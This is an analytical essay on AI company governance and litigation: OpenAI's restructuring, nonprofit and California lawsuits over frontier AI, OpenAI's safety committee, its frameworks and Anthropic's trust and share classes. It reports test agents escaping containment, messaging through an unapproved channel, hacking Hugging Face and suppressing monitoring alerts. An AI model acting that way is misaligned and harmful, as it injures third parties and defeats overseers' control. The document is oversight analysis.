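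Members of the public can only ask an official to act. In an early letter, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen argued that if OpenAI's nonprofit no longer served its purpose, California law required the state to dissolve it and give its assets to other charities. In September 2025, the group asked both attorneys general to reject the restructuring. They approved a revised version the next month, and Public Citizen had no right to appeal.

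### Emails, statements and signed documents

Because of these rules on standing, it matters who received a promise as well as which document contains it.

| Where the promise appears | Who could sue over it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' emails | A donor whose gift depended on them | Proving that the donor set a condition |
| OpenAI Charter or a blog post | Usually nobody, on the strength of the statement alone | OpenAI made the statement to everyone in general |
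| Signed gift agreement | The donor, if it reserves that right | Persuading the charity to sign |
| Nonprofit's certificate | The attorney general or a sitting director | A broad purpose and deferential courts |

The 2015 emails are hard to read as a firm condition that everything be open source, partly because people use email to think aloud. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied, "Yup." The nonprofit's certificate adds little to Musk's case, since it promised open source only "when applicable" and did not forbid a for-profit subsidiary.

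Musk cannot have relied on the OpenAI Charter when he made his direct gifts, because they stopped in 2017 and OpenAI published the Charter in 2018. A later donor might argue that the Charter persuaded them to give, but would still have to show that OpenAI had accepted the Charter as a condition of the gift.

In the earlier example, a board releases a model despite a failed safety test. If a founder had emailed a donor ten years before that the lab would "never ship anything that fails our tests," the donor would have to show that the founder could speak for the lab, that the gift depended on the promise, and that "our tests" included one that didn't exist when the email was sent. A two-page grant agreement could have dealt with all of this by naming an outside evaluator, requiring the lab to pass its tests and letting the donor seek an injunction. The lab might have refused to sign, but the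 donor would have learned that before giving the money.

### The suit to stop frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits, which had previously asked officials to act, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco's state court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), named for one of the four plaintiffs, lists Tyler Whitmer among their lawyers. Whitmer had earlier worked with Not For Private Gain to oppose OpenAI's restructuring.

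The suit doesn't depend on any company's certificate or mission. It relies on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The plaintiffs say five practices are unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- building AI that matches or far exceeds human intelligence;
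- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe;
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers; and
- putting models into use that the companies may be unable to contain.

They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of a whole community. They are asking the judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced versions of their chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

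The statute suits a case about future harm better than charity law does. A court can stop someone who merely "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, as the California Attorney General notes in an unrelated complaint, *People v. Hyundai*. But since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The four nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

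That may be enough in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organization has standing if it spends money responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as it would have spent that money even without a lawsuit. Federal courts are stricter. The US Supreme Court said in 2024 that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing." In 2025 a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a suit over AI risk brought by Tam Hunt, a lawyer who claimed a personal stake based on expertise in AI safety, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*. The court let Hunt amend most of the claims. The nonprofits were sensible to file in state court, and standing is probably not their biggest problem.

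The plaintiffs' biggest problem is the remedy. As the forum post *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen* points out about suits of this kind, American courts are more willing to stop someone from repeating a harm than to prevent one that has never happened. The plaintiffs' best answer is that some of the harm has already happened. Their complaint opens with OpenAI's agents hacking another company in July 2026 and goes on to incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. But the footnotes attribute the incidents in the opening paragraph to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google and Meta can ask why a judge should halt their work as well.

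The companies will probably also argue that the California legislature has already chosen how to regulate them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety policies and follow them, but it does not forbid them to build more capable models, and Section 17200 can't be used to ban what another statute clearly permits. The plaintiffs could reply that requiring a safety policy does not permit whatever a company does next. That seems right, since a driver's license doesn't permit dangerous driving. But a judge who accepts that reply may still decline to set national AI policy in a San Francisco court.

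A complete freeze therefore looks unlikely. A narrower order has a better chance, such as one that forbids a company to test hacking agents without isolating them from the internet. That order would address the kind of incidents that have occurred, and a judge could tell whether the company had obeyed it.

No defendant had responded in court by November 13, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. State officials have brought similar cases without having to show a loss of their own. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the judge to bar new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. This was a statement to the public, like the OpenAI Charter, and it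 gave nobody a clear right to sue if OpenAI resumed early.

Musk used statements by OpenAI's founders as evidence of a promise. The nonprofits' complaint uses AI executives' statements as evidence of danger, quoting Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei on the chance of disaster, along with Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. This approach avoids the question of who received a promise, because any plaintiff with standing can use an admission. It also gives companies a reason to say less about the risks they see.

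## OpenAI's safety oversight in practice, including the July 2026 break-in

The fullest public account of how OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) uses its powers came out of Musk's failed lawsuit. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said that on many other occasions the committee's questions, or its requests for more data before a final review, ended up delaying a model. He also said that the company had not pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain, which quoted the transcript in September 2026.

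The restructuring agreements don't make clear whether a release must wait for the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. In the testimony, Kolter mentions a final review, which suggests that releases wait. CNMO's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) also reports that the committee makes the final decision on new models, including Astra, which OpenAI deployed in early September. But the public still doesn't know when or why the committee asked for its two delays, and the testimony would fit either a week spent finishing paperwork or three months spent fixing a dangerous flaw.

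The delays seem to have applied to releases, but the most serious known safety failure since the restructuring happened while OpenAI was still testing its models.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. Not For Private Gain summarizes reports by OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR that describe about 1,200 agents trading messages through an unapproved channel. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

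OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face said the attack had reached five customer datasets, in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Under the safety-and-security clause, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. At least four choices OpenAI made before the attack would count as safety issues on any sensible reading of that clause.

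| When | What happened | The safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| From May | Staff noticed agents exchanging messages but did not grasp what it meant | Whether to investigate |
| June 27 | Responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required" | Whether to continue after a warning |
| July 4 to 7 | Agents crashed an internal server; OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later | When to resume work |
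| Throughout | OpenAI did not run its monitors of models' written reasoning on these tests | How closely to supervise |

Not For Private Gain argues that these details strongly suggest OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack. That judgment relies partly on hindsight, since the responders on June 27 did not know that hundreds of agents would attack another company. The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse, because OpenAI could have turned its monitors on without any warning, and in March it had published an article on how it monitors its internal coding agents for misbehavior.

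OpenAI has since announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. It said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident. In August it paused many of the training and testing jobs involving Astra until they met stricter security rules, and it restarted its largest training run on August 28. On September 25 it announced a pause in training its most capable models, and that pause ended on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

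More monitoring may not be enough, because OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### Part-time overseers

Nobody has said publicly whether the SSC knew about the warnings before July 21, when OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is equipped to discover such warnings on its own. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September.

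Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's case that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety," and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization." Not For Private Gain treats this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the Foundation's other job. Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation had safety researchers, so his remark may not show this.

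The Foundation could fix the staffing problem itself. Paragraph 13 of the California Attorney General's 2025 memorandum requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the SSC has no engineers of its own to read test logs, the most likely reason is that the Foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on OpenAI Group's board, have not asked for any.

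Not For Private Gain also reported that six of the ten Foundation directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of them, Adam D'Angelo, was on the SSC in November 2025. He runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer. A delay to a model could cost such a customer money. The clause forbids committee members to take that into account, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

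The memorandum set two deadlines that bear on these complaints. The first was for the Foundation to have a second director with no seat on OpenAI Group's board, and the Foundation met it about seven weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano. Paragraph 14 calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), and Christiano was not a director when the parties signed. Read strictly, the paragraph required an existing director to leave OpenAI Group's board, which would have reduced the number of people on both boards, whereas adding Christiano only reduced their share of the Foundation's board. But "current" could also mean current at the deadline, and an attorney general would be unlikely to sue over the difference. Christiano also looks more independent than a long-serving director who had given up one of two seats. On joining, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including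 OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level.

The other deadline concerns OpenAI Group's first annual report on its progress toward the mission, which paragraph 17 requires it to make fully public. None had appeared by early September, and it is unclear whether one has appeared since. Not For Private Gain expected it around late October, a year after the restructuring, but paragraph 17 requires a report only "at least annually," so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover the SSC's part in the decisions that led to the break-in, what OpenAI thinks "safety and security" includes, and whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Paragraph 17 does not require any of this, so a report that focused on medical research and free tools for schools might well comply.

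### From a bad decision to a breach

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the safety-and-security clause because of the break-in. The suspicion is fair, but the clause restricts what directors and SSC members may consider, so a plaintiff would first have to show a court that some of them made a decision. There is no public account of a director taking part in any of the four decisions in the table. If engineers made them all, the clause did not apply, and a stockholder would have to bring an oversight claim instead, which is hard to win against a board with a safety committee.

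A plaintiff could try to link the engineers' choices to the directors, for example by showing that the board approved a launch date for Astra that left no time to interrupt the tests. Approving that schedule would be a decision with obvious consequences for safety, even if the directors never heard about the server crash.

The plaintiff would then have to prove that the directors resumed the tests for a reason the clause forbids. The case would be strong if a slide shown to the directors on July 6 had estimated the revenue OpenAI would lose by keeping the tests paused, and the minutes showed that they discussed it. But if the directors had resumed the tests because they thought the world needed to know quickly what these models could do, they would have complied with the clause, even if the decision was unwise.

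The wording of the mission makes it harder to prove that directors acted for the forbidden reason. In a February 2026 essay in Claims Journal, a scholar of nonprofit governance noted that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, and argued that this would make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. The change matters less than the scholar suggests, because the mission in the nonprofit's certificate has had its present wording since 2020 and does not contain the word. But the scholar is right that accountability will be hard, because directors who must consider only whether AGI "benefits all of humanity" can count speed as a benefit.

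Damages would also require a knowing breach and a loss to the company. The break-in may have cost OpenAI money through investigations and delays, and a judgment in California's favor would add to the loss. An injunction would be more useful, but it could cover only future tests.

Almost all the evidence on these points is private. It includes

- what anyone told the SSC or either board between May and July;
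- who decided to resume testing on July 7, and why;
- the SSC's contract with OpenAI Group and the 2024 resolution that defines its authority; and
- most of the other incidents. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

Stockholders can request some board records, but members of the public depend on what OpenAI publishes and on what an attorney general can extract.

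### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had approved the restructuring. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit it because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). In September Bonta opened an investigation of the break-in, and he served a subpoena on September 30. On November 16 the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

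California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke section 17200, the state's unfair-competition law, and that its testing is a public nuisance. Four nonprofits had brought the same two kinds of claim against the AI industry a few days earlier. Bonta has an easier task than the nonprofits because the state does not have to show a loss of its own and is asking for safer practices at one company rather than a halt to frontier AI.

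According to the state, OpenAI assured the public that it robustly monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued despite signs that its safeguards were inadequate. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

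OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major lab has identified. Other labs do share parts of the problem. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, notes testimony to Congress that many labs mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they test, or just instruct the models to behave. Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into other organizations' systems during tests. But according to Not For Private Gain, those cases began with a contractor's configuration mistakes, whereas OpenAI's agents found and exploited an unknown flaw and worked together at large scale. OpenAI had also seen signs of trouble for weeks. Pusateri's point might persuade a judge that the whole industry needs rules, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

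Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 memorandum, and the complaint's introduction does not mention it. The memorandum did not bar a suit, because in it Bonta reserved all other rights. Suing for breach of the memorandum would have been harder because it contains no penalties, OpenAI Group is not a party to it, and a claim based on the safety-and-security clause would require proof of what the directors were thinking. Under section 17200, the state can instead compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did.

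The memorandum could still support a different complaint. In paragraph 18, OpenAI agreed to meet regularly with the attorney general's office and to provide "timely information about its operations" for those meetings. If OpenAI withheld the full list of incidents from the meetings, it may have broken that promise, although the paragraph gives the office no right to any particular document.

Under section 17200, the state can seek $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court counted each user who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, but profits may be hard to trace to a failed experiment.

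An injunction would matter more. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every test of a model with hacking skills, OpenAI could not amend the order, and disobeying it would be contempt of court. The order would also be more specific than any commitment in OpenAI's certificate or the memorandum.

Naming the Foundation as a defendant is awkward because any penalty it pays would come out of the charitable assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect. But the Foundation agreed to supervise OpenAI Group, and leaving it out would have suggested that the state did not take that role seriously.

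### Two frameworks

Headwaters Wire reports that the state also alleges OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's voluntary policy for deciding when a model is safe to develop and release. OpenAI can rewrite it at will, and breaking it is not in itself illegal. But if OpenAI tells customers it follows the framework when it doesn't, the state can use the framework in court under section 17200.

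SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the maximum under section 17200. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A developer may change its framework if it promptly publishes the new version and explains any material change.

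In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and lists what OpenAI left out.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reach a "critical" level of danger | OpenAI stops developing them further | No such commitment |
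| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on tests | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Judging risks and safeguards | The job of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Not assigned to that group |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |
| Penalty under SB 53 | None, if the other document is the one OpenAI must follow | Up to $1 million per violation |

The gap on internal models is the most striking, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI had not released. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so the state might argue that OpenAI's document is inadequate. That would be harder to prove than a breach of a clear promise.

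No public evidence shows why OpenAI promised less in its May 2026 framework, but the threat of penalties may have contributed. The timing is consistent with that explanation, since a watchdog group had accused OpenAI in February of violating SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. A careful lawyer would also advise a company to promise only what it is sure of doing if it could be fined for falling short. But a document written to satisfy two sets of regulators would probably have been narrower anyway. OpenAI also kept the Preparedness Framework in effect, so the new document need not have changed how it tests models.

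The fines alone seem too small to explain the difference. Directors have more to fear from Delaware law, which treats knowingly breaking a statute such as SB 53 as bad faith. If OpenAI leaves a promise out of the Frontier Governance Framework, its directors can knowingly break that promise without violating SB 53.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much discretion the voluntary framework leaves the company. OpenAI had said it would update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached a critical level, since the document contained no safeguards for such models. It had last updated the document in April 2025, and the text still did not mention that OpenAI now consists of two organizations. In August, OpenAI announced new safeguards and said it would revise the framework to match, but by September 1 it had classed Astra as critical for hacking without making the promised update. Not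 For Private Gain credits OpenAI for slowing its training but criticizes it for improvising protections it should have settled in advance.

OpenAI deployed Astra within days. If the SSC has the final say on releases, it presumably approved this one, and it could have required a revised framework first. It may have examined the improvised safeguards closely and found them sufficient, but neither OpenAI nor Kolter has published the committee's reasoning.

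If a board released a model despite a failed safety test, as in the earlier hypothetical, the outcome would now depend on which framework contained the test. If the test were in the Frontier Governance Framework, the release would violate SB 53 and the state could seek a penalty. If it were only in the Preparedness Framework, the state would need to find a misleading statement, which OpenAI could avoid making by announcing before the release that it no longer used the test.

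## Anthropic's certificate and Long-Term Benefit Trust before and after its 2026 share offering

OpenAI Group's certificate limits what directors may consider on safety issues, while Anthropic has put more weight on who the directors are. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation names a public benefit, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The board weighs that benefit against other interests under the usual rules for a public benefit corporation (PBC). Those rules protect almost any informed decision by disinterested directors, so it matters a lot who chooses the directors. Anthropic gave much of the power to choose them to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

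Anthropic went public in November 2026. On November 20, it announced that it had closed an offering of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers got roughly 6 percent of the company but almost no say in running it, because Anthropic had issued its seven co-founders a special share with a majority of the general stockholder vote.

### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

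In 2023, Anthropic based its case for the trust on externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers and workers can bargain with a company over the risks it creates for them, but the general public can't. Anthropic thought AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology, before laws and social norms had caught up. It wanted the trust for extreme events, for example, to make sure the company's leaders had reason to test models for catastrophic risks instead of making it their top priority to launch before competitors. It did not expect the trust to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions.

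Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, wrote the same year in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. Such a trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, beneficiaries such as a donor's grandchildren can sue a trustee who neglects them. The purpose of Anthropic's trust matches the company's, and the five trustees must use their powers to see that the company combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects.

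Anthropic's board picked the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors for one-year terms after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The trustees may ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse some requests, such as those that would expose confidential customer information or cost far more than they could be worth.

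A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can enforce it, so the trust agreement gave that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough. The Delaware statute that Morley and colleagues cite covers noncharitable trusts, so the attorney general probably lacks the supervisory role here that the office has over the OpenAI Foundation. If the trustees ignored a serious danger that Anthropic had created, the right to sue them would belong to Anthropic itself and to investors who might profit from the danger. Stockholders are much more likely to sue trustees for being too strict than for being too lenient.

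The trustees' power over Anthropic comes from Class T stock, which lets them elect and remove certain directors and entitles them to advance notice of some major actions by the company. In 2023 the company planned for the trust to elect one of five directors, then two, then three.

The trustees and the stockholders could agree to amend this arrangement, and the trustees and the board could do so until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe," needed because the trust was an experiment, and said the required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power.

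### Reading the certificates from outside

The failsafe worried people who otherwise liked the idea of the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the vote required. It argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

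*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examines the certificate and its earlier versions, which were obtained from the State of Delaware in 2024. Most of the certificate was standard except for the public benefit, the Class T provisions and the rules on board seats, which gave the trust the power to elect two of five directors in July 2024 and three that November. The certificate also defined a "Transfer Approval Threshold" for stockholder votes affecting the trust's stock. The paper describes the protections for Class T as seemingly consistent with an honest attempt to make the trust independent, but leaves open whether they were complete.

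Anthropic amended the certificate again in September 2026. A pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the new version that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several other classes. But loops concluded that the override had to be in the trust agreement, which nobody outside could read. A failsafe works better there because, under section 242 of the General Corporation Law, a class of stock normally gets its own vote on a certificate amendment that would harm its special rights, while the trust agreement can tell the trustees how to use their stock or replace them.

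The certificate also referred to a "Voting Agreement" involving the trust. Loops noted that this private contract might require the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. An outsider could therefore learn from the certificate how many directors the trust elected, but not how freely it chose them.

On October 22, 2026, the trust's terms were still undisclosed, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. Four days later Anthropic filed its registration statement for the offering, with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists five certificate and bylaw documents among them, along with the trust agreement and the founders' agreement. The trust agreement is therefore now public, more than three years after Anthropic announced the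 trust. Rijo lists no document called the Voting Agreement, but does list a newer stockholders' agreement that may have replaced it.

Bilanz also says the trust can block important company decisions. The 2023 accounts mention only advance notice, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that Class T stock has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. These descriptions are compatible if the trust can block changes to its own rights but must otherwise act through the directors it elects.

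### Five classes of stock

Since the offering, Anthropic has had five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | An LLC owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
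| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects the Class T directors | No |

Classes F and T have one share each. The Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote however much new stock Anthropic issues (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of that equity. The Class F vote would stay the same even if they gave away all but a small part of it.

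In a draft of the filing, Anthropic justified the founders' vote by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," as quoted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), Ya Libnan's copy of a Reuters report. A majority of the founders still in the LLC decides how to vote the share, so any four of the seven can control most of Anthropic's general stockholder vote. If no majority agrees, the share follows the split among Class A votes. For example, if 60 percent of Class A votes favored a proposal while the founders were deadlocked, the Class F votes would also divide 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass.

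The Class F share ceases to exist once the LLC has had fewer than three founders remaining in it for 90 days. Until then it keeps its full voting power, so if only three founders were left, two of them could direct 50.1 percent of the vote.

Rijo reports that two charities have given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, irrevocable authority to vote their shares, which extends the founders' control. Anthropic has put another 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. They are worth about $70 billion at the offering price, but they are Class N shares, so the fund can't use them to elect directors.

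With a majority of the stockholder vote, the founders can block a takeover that every other investor wants. They should also be able to pass most amendments to the certificate, including one that removed the public benefit, unless the certificate requires a larger or separate vote. The board would have to propose that amendment first, which is one reason the trust's share of board seats matters.

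### Whose director is the seventh?

Anthropic says in its registration statement that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who will form a majority of the authorized board. The November 16 Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a more complicated arrangement, in which the trust directly elects three directors and other stockholders elect another three in a vote that the founders dominate. In this account, the trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

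Both accounts can be right, because the seventh seat belongs to Class T and the trust therefore formally has four of the seven directors. But it can appoint and remove only three of them on its own. "Majority" describes which share elects the directors, and "generally" allows for an exception.

The seventh director could be quite independent, because the trust can't dismiss this director over the committee's objection and the committee can't dismiss a Class T director by itself. That protection might suit someone who wants to vote on the merits. But the committee can wait for a candidate it likes, and the trust can't make it decide sooner.

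A long wait to fill a trust seat would help the founders. In October, the trust's fourth seat had been empty for months, leaving three directors on each side of the seven-seat board, and loops reported that the chief executive could then break ties. If that rule survived the offering, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have the deciding vote while that seat was empty. The trust would still have a majority of the *authorized* seats, as the registration statement says, but could not win a contested vote.

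| | October 2026 | After the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Elected by the trust | 4 | 3 |
| Elected by the trust with the committee's consent | None | 1 |
| Elected by common stockholders | 2 | 3, with the founders holding 50.1 percent of the vote |
| Elected by preferred stockholders | 1 | None |

On this comparison, the offering eliminated the investors' own board seat and weakened the trust's control over one of its four seats. Both changes favored the founders. But the first column may overstate how freely the trust could act before the offering, because the private Voting Agreement could have contained a similar consent rule.

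Listed companies usually need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's voting power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, a founder and Dario's sister, on the committee, where she can help decide whom the trust may appoint.

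### Founders and employees together

The S-1 lets the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer on AI. The employees vote through Class E stock, which has no economic value and carries votes on only a short list of subjects. In effect, the 2023 failsafe has passed from a supermajority of all stockholders to Anthropic's employees.

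The trust needs some outside check. Its trustees choose their own successors, its share never expires, and no voter or public official can remove a trustee. If the trustees became careless or fixated on an odd idea, Anthropic could not correct the problem without an override. Requiring the employees' agreement prevents the founders from using the override whenever they are unhappy with the trust. Outside investors, who have the clearest financial reason to remove a cautious trust, can't start the process by themselves.

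But the founders are among the people the trust is supposed to supervise. The other half of the override belongs to employees whom the founders hired and lead, many of whom own stock. OpenAI's board gave way to a staff revolt in 2023, and Anthropic's trust could face similar pressure. Anthropic's employees might judge a dispute more calmly, since many joined because of the company's mission. They might also believe the founders understand the mission better than a trustee who meets the company a few times a year.

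Holders of Class E stock lose it if they go to work for a rival, Rijo reports. This keeps competitors from gathering votes, but it also removes the vote of a safety researcher who leaves for another lab because Anthropic has become reckless. The employees who remain to vote on the trust's future would, on average, be more satisfied with the founders than those who left.

If the founders and employees weakened the trust, no state official would have a set period to object. California's attorney general has 21 days to object when OpenAI changes its mission, but Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had charitable assets to protect or a restructuring to negotiate.

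### Opt-ins, courts and safety rules

Anthropic's certificate probably does not make a failure to balance the three interests count as bad faith, as section 365(c) of the General Corporation Law would allow. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* goes through the 2024 version article by article and reports no such clause, and neither the Associated Press nor Reuters mentioned one in covering the new filings. On the cover of its registration statement, Anthropic describes the balancing duty in the statute's terms and adds nothing. A company selling shares partly on its unusual governance would have had good reason to mention a rule that put its directors' own money at risk.

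The new certificate could still contain a short clause, and the exhibits would show whether it does. If it doesn't, Anthropic's directors have the statute's default protection from damages.

Companies going public also tend to limit where stockholders may sue. Section 115 of the General Corporation Law allows a certificate or bylaws to require that claims about the company's internal affairs be brought only in Delaware's courts, and Anthropic probably adopted such a clause. The clause would determine where a stockholder could sue directors for disloyalty. It would not stop California's attorney general from suing Anthropic in California over its statements to the public, because that suit would not concern the company's internal affairs.

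Outsiders have reported no safety test in the certificate and no reference to the company's safety policy. The closest provision loops found requires Anthropic to give the trust advance notice when it transfers a sufficiently capable model or when a majority of its shares changes hands. The transfer rule depends on what a model can do, as a binding safety condition would, but it requires only notice, not a passed test. It also seems aimed at handing a model to someone else, and selling access to it over the internet is probably not a transfer.

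The trust's one share is also far below the minimum stake needed to sue over the balancing requirement. The trust can elect directors and dismiss three of them, but if the directors ignored the public benefit, it would almost certainly have to ask a stockholder with a large enough stake to sue.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's most specific safety commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document it first published in September 2023. The policy calls for stronger safeguards as models gain more dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help substantially with building biological weapons. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

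Anthropic's board can change the Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 version required it to consult the trust first, and the October 2024 version added that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose the changes. The trustees can object when consulted but cannot block a change. They have more influence through the directors they elect, who have to approve any revision.

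Two revisions show how much the board's power matters in practice. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that was about to apply, so that it no longer covered some sophisticated insiders trying to steal a model. The change may have been sensible, since an employee with legitimate access is very hard to stop, but its timing shows the weakness of a rule that a company can rewrite shortly before having to meet it.

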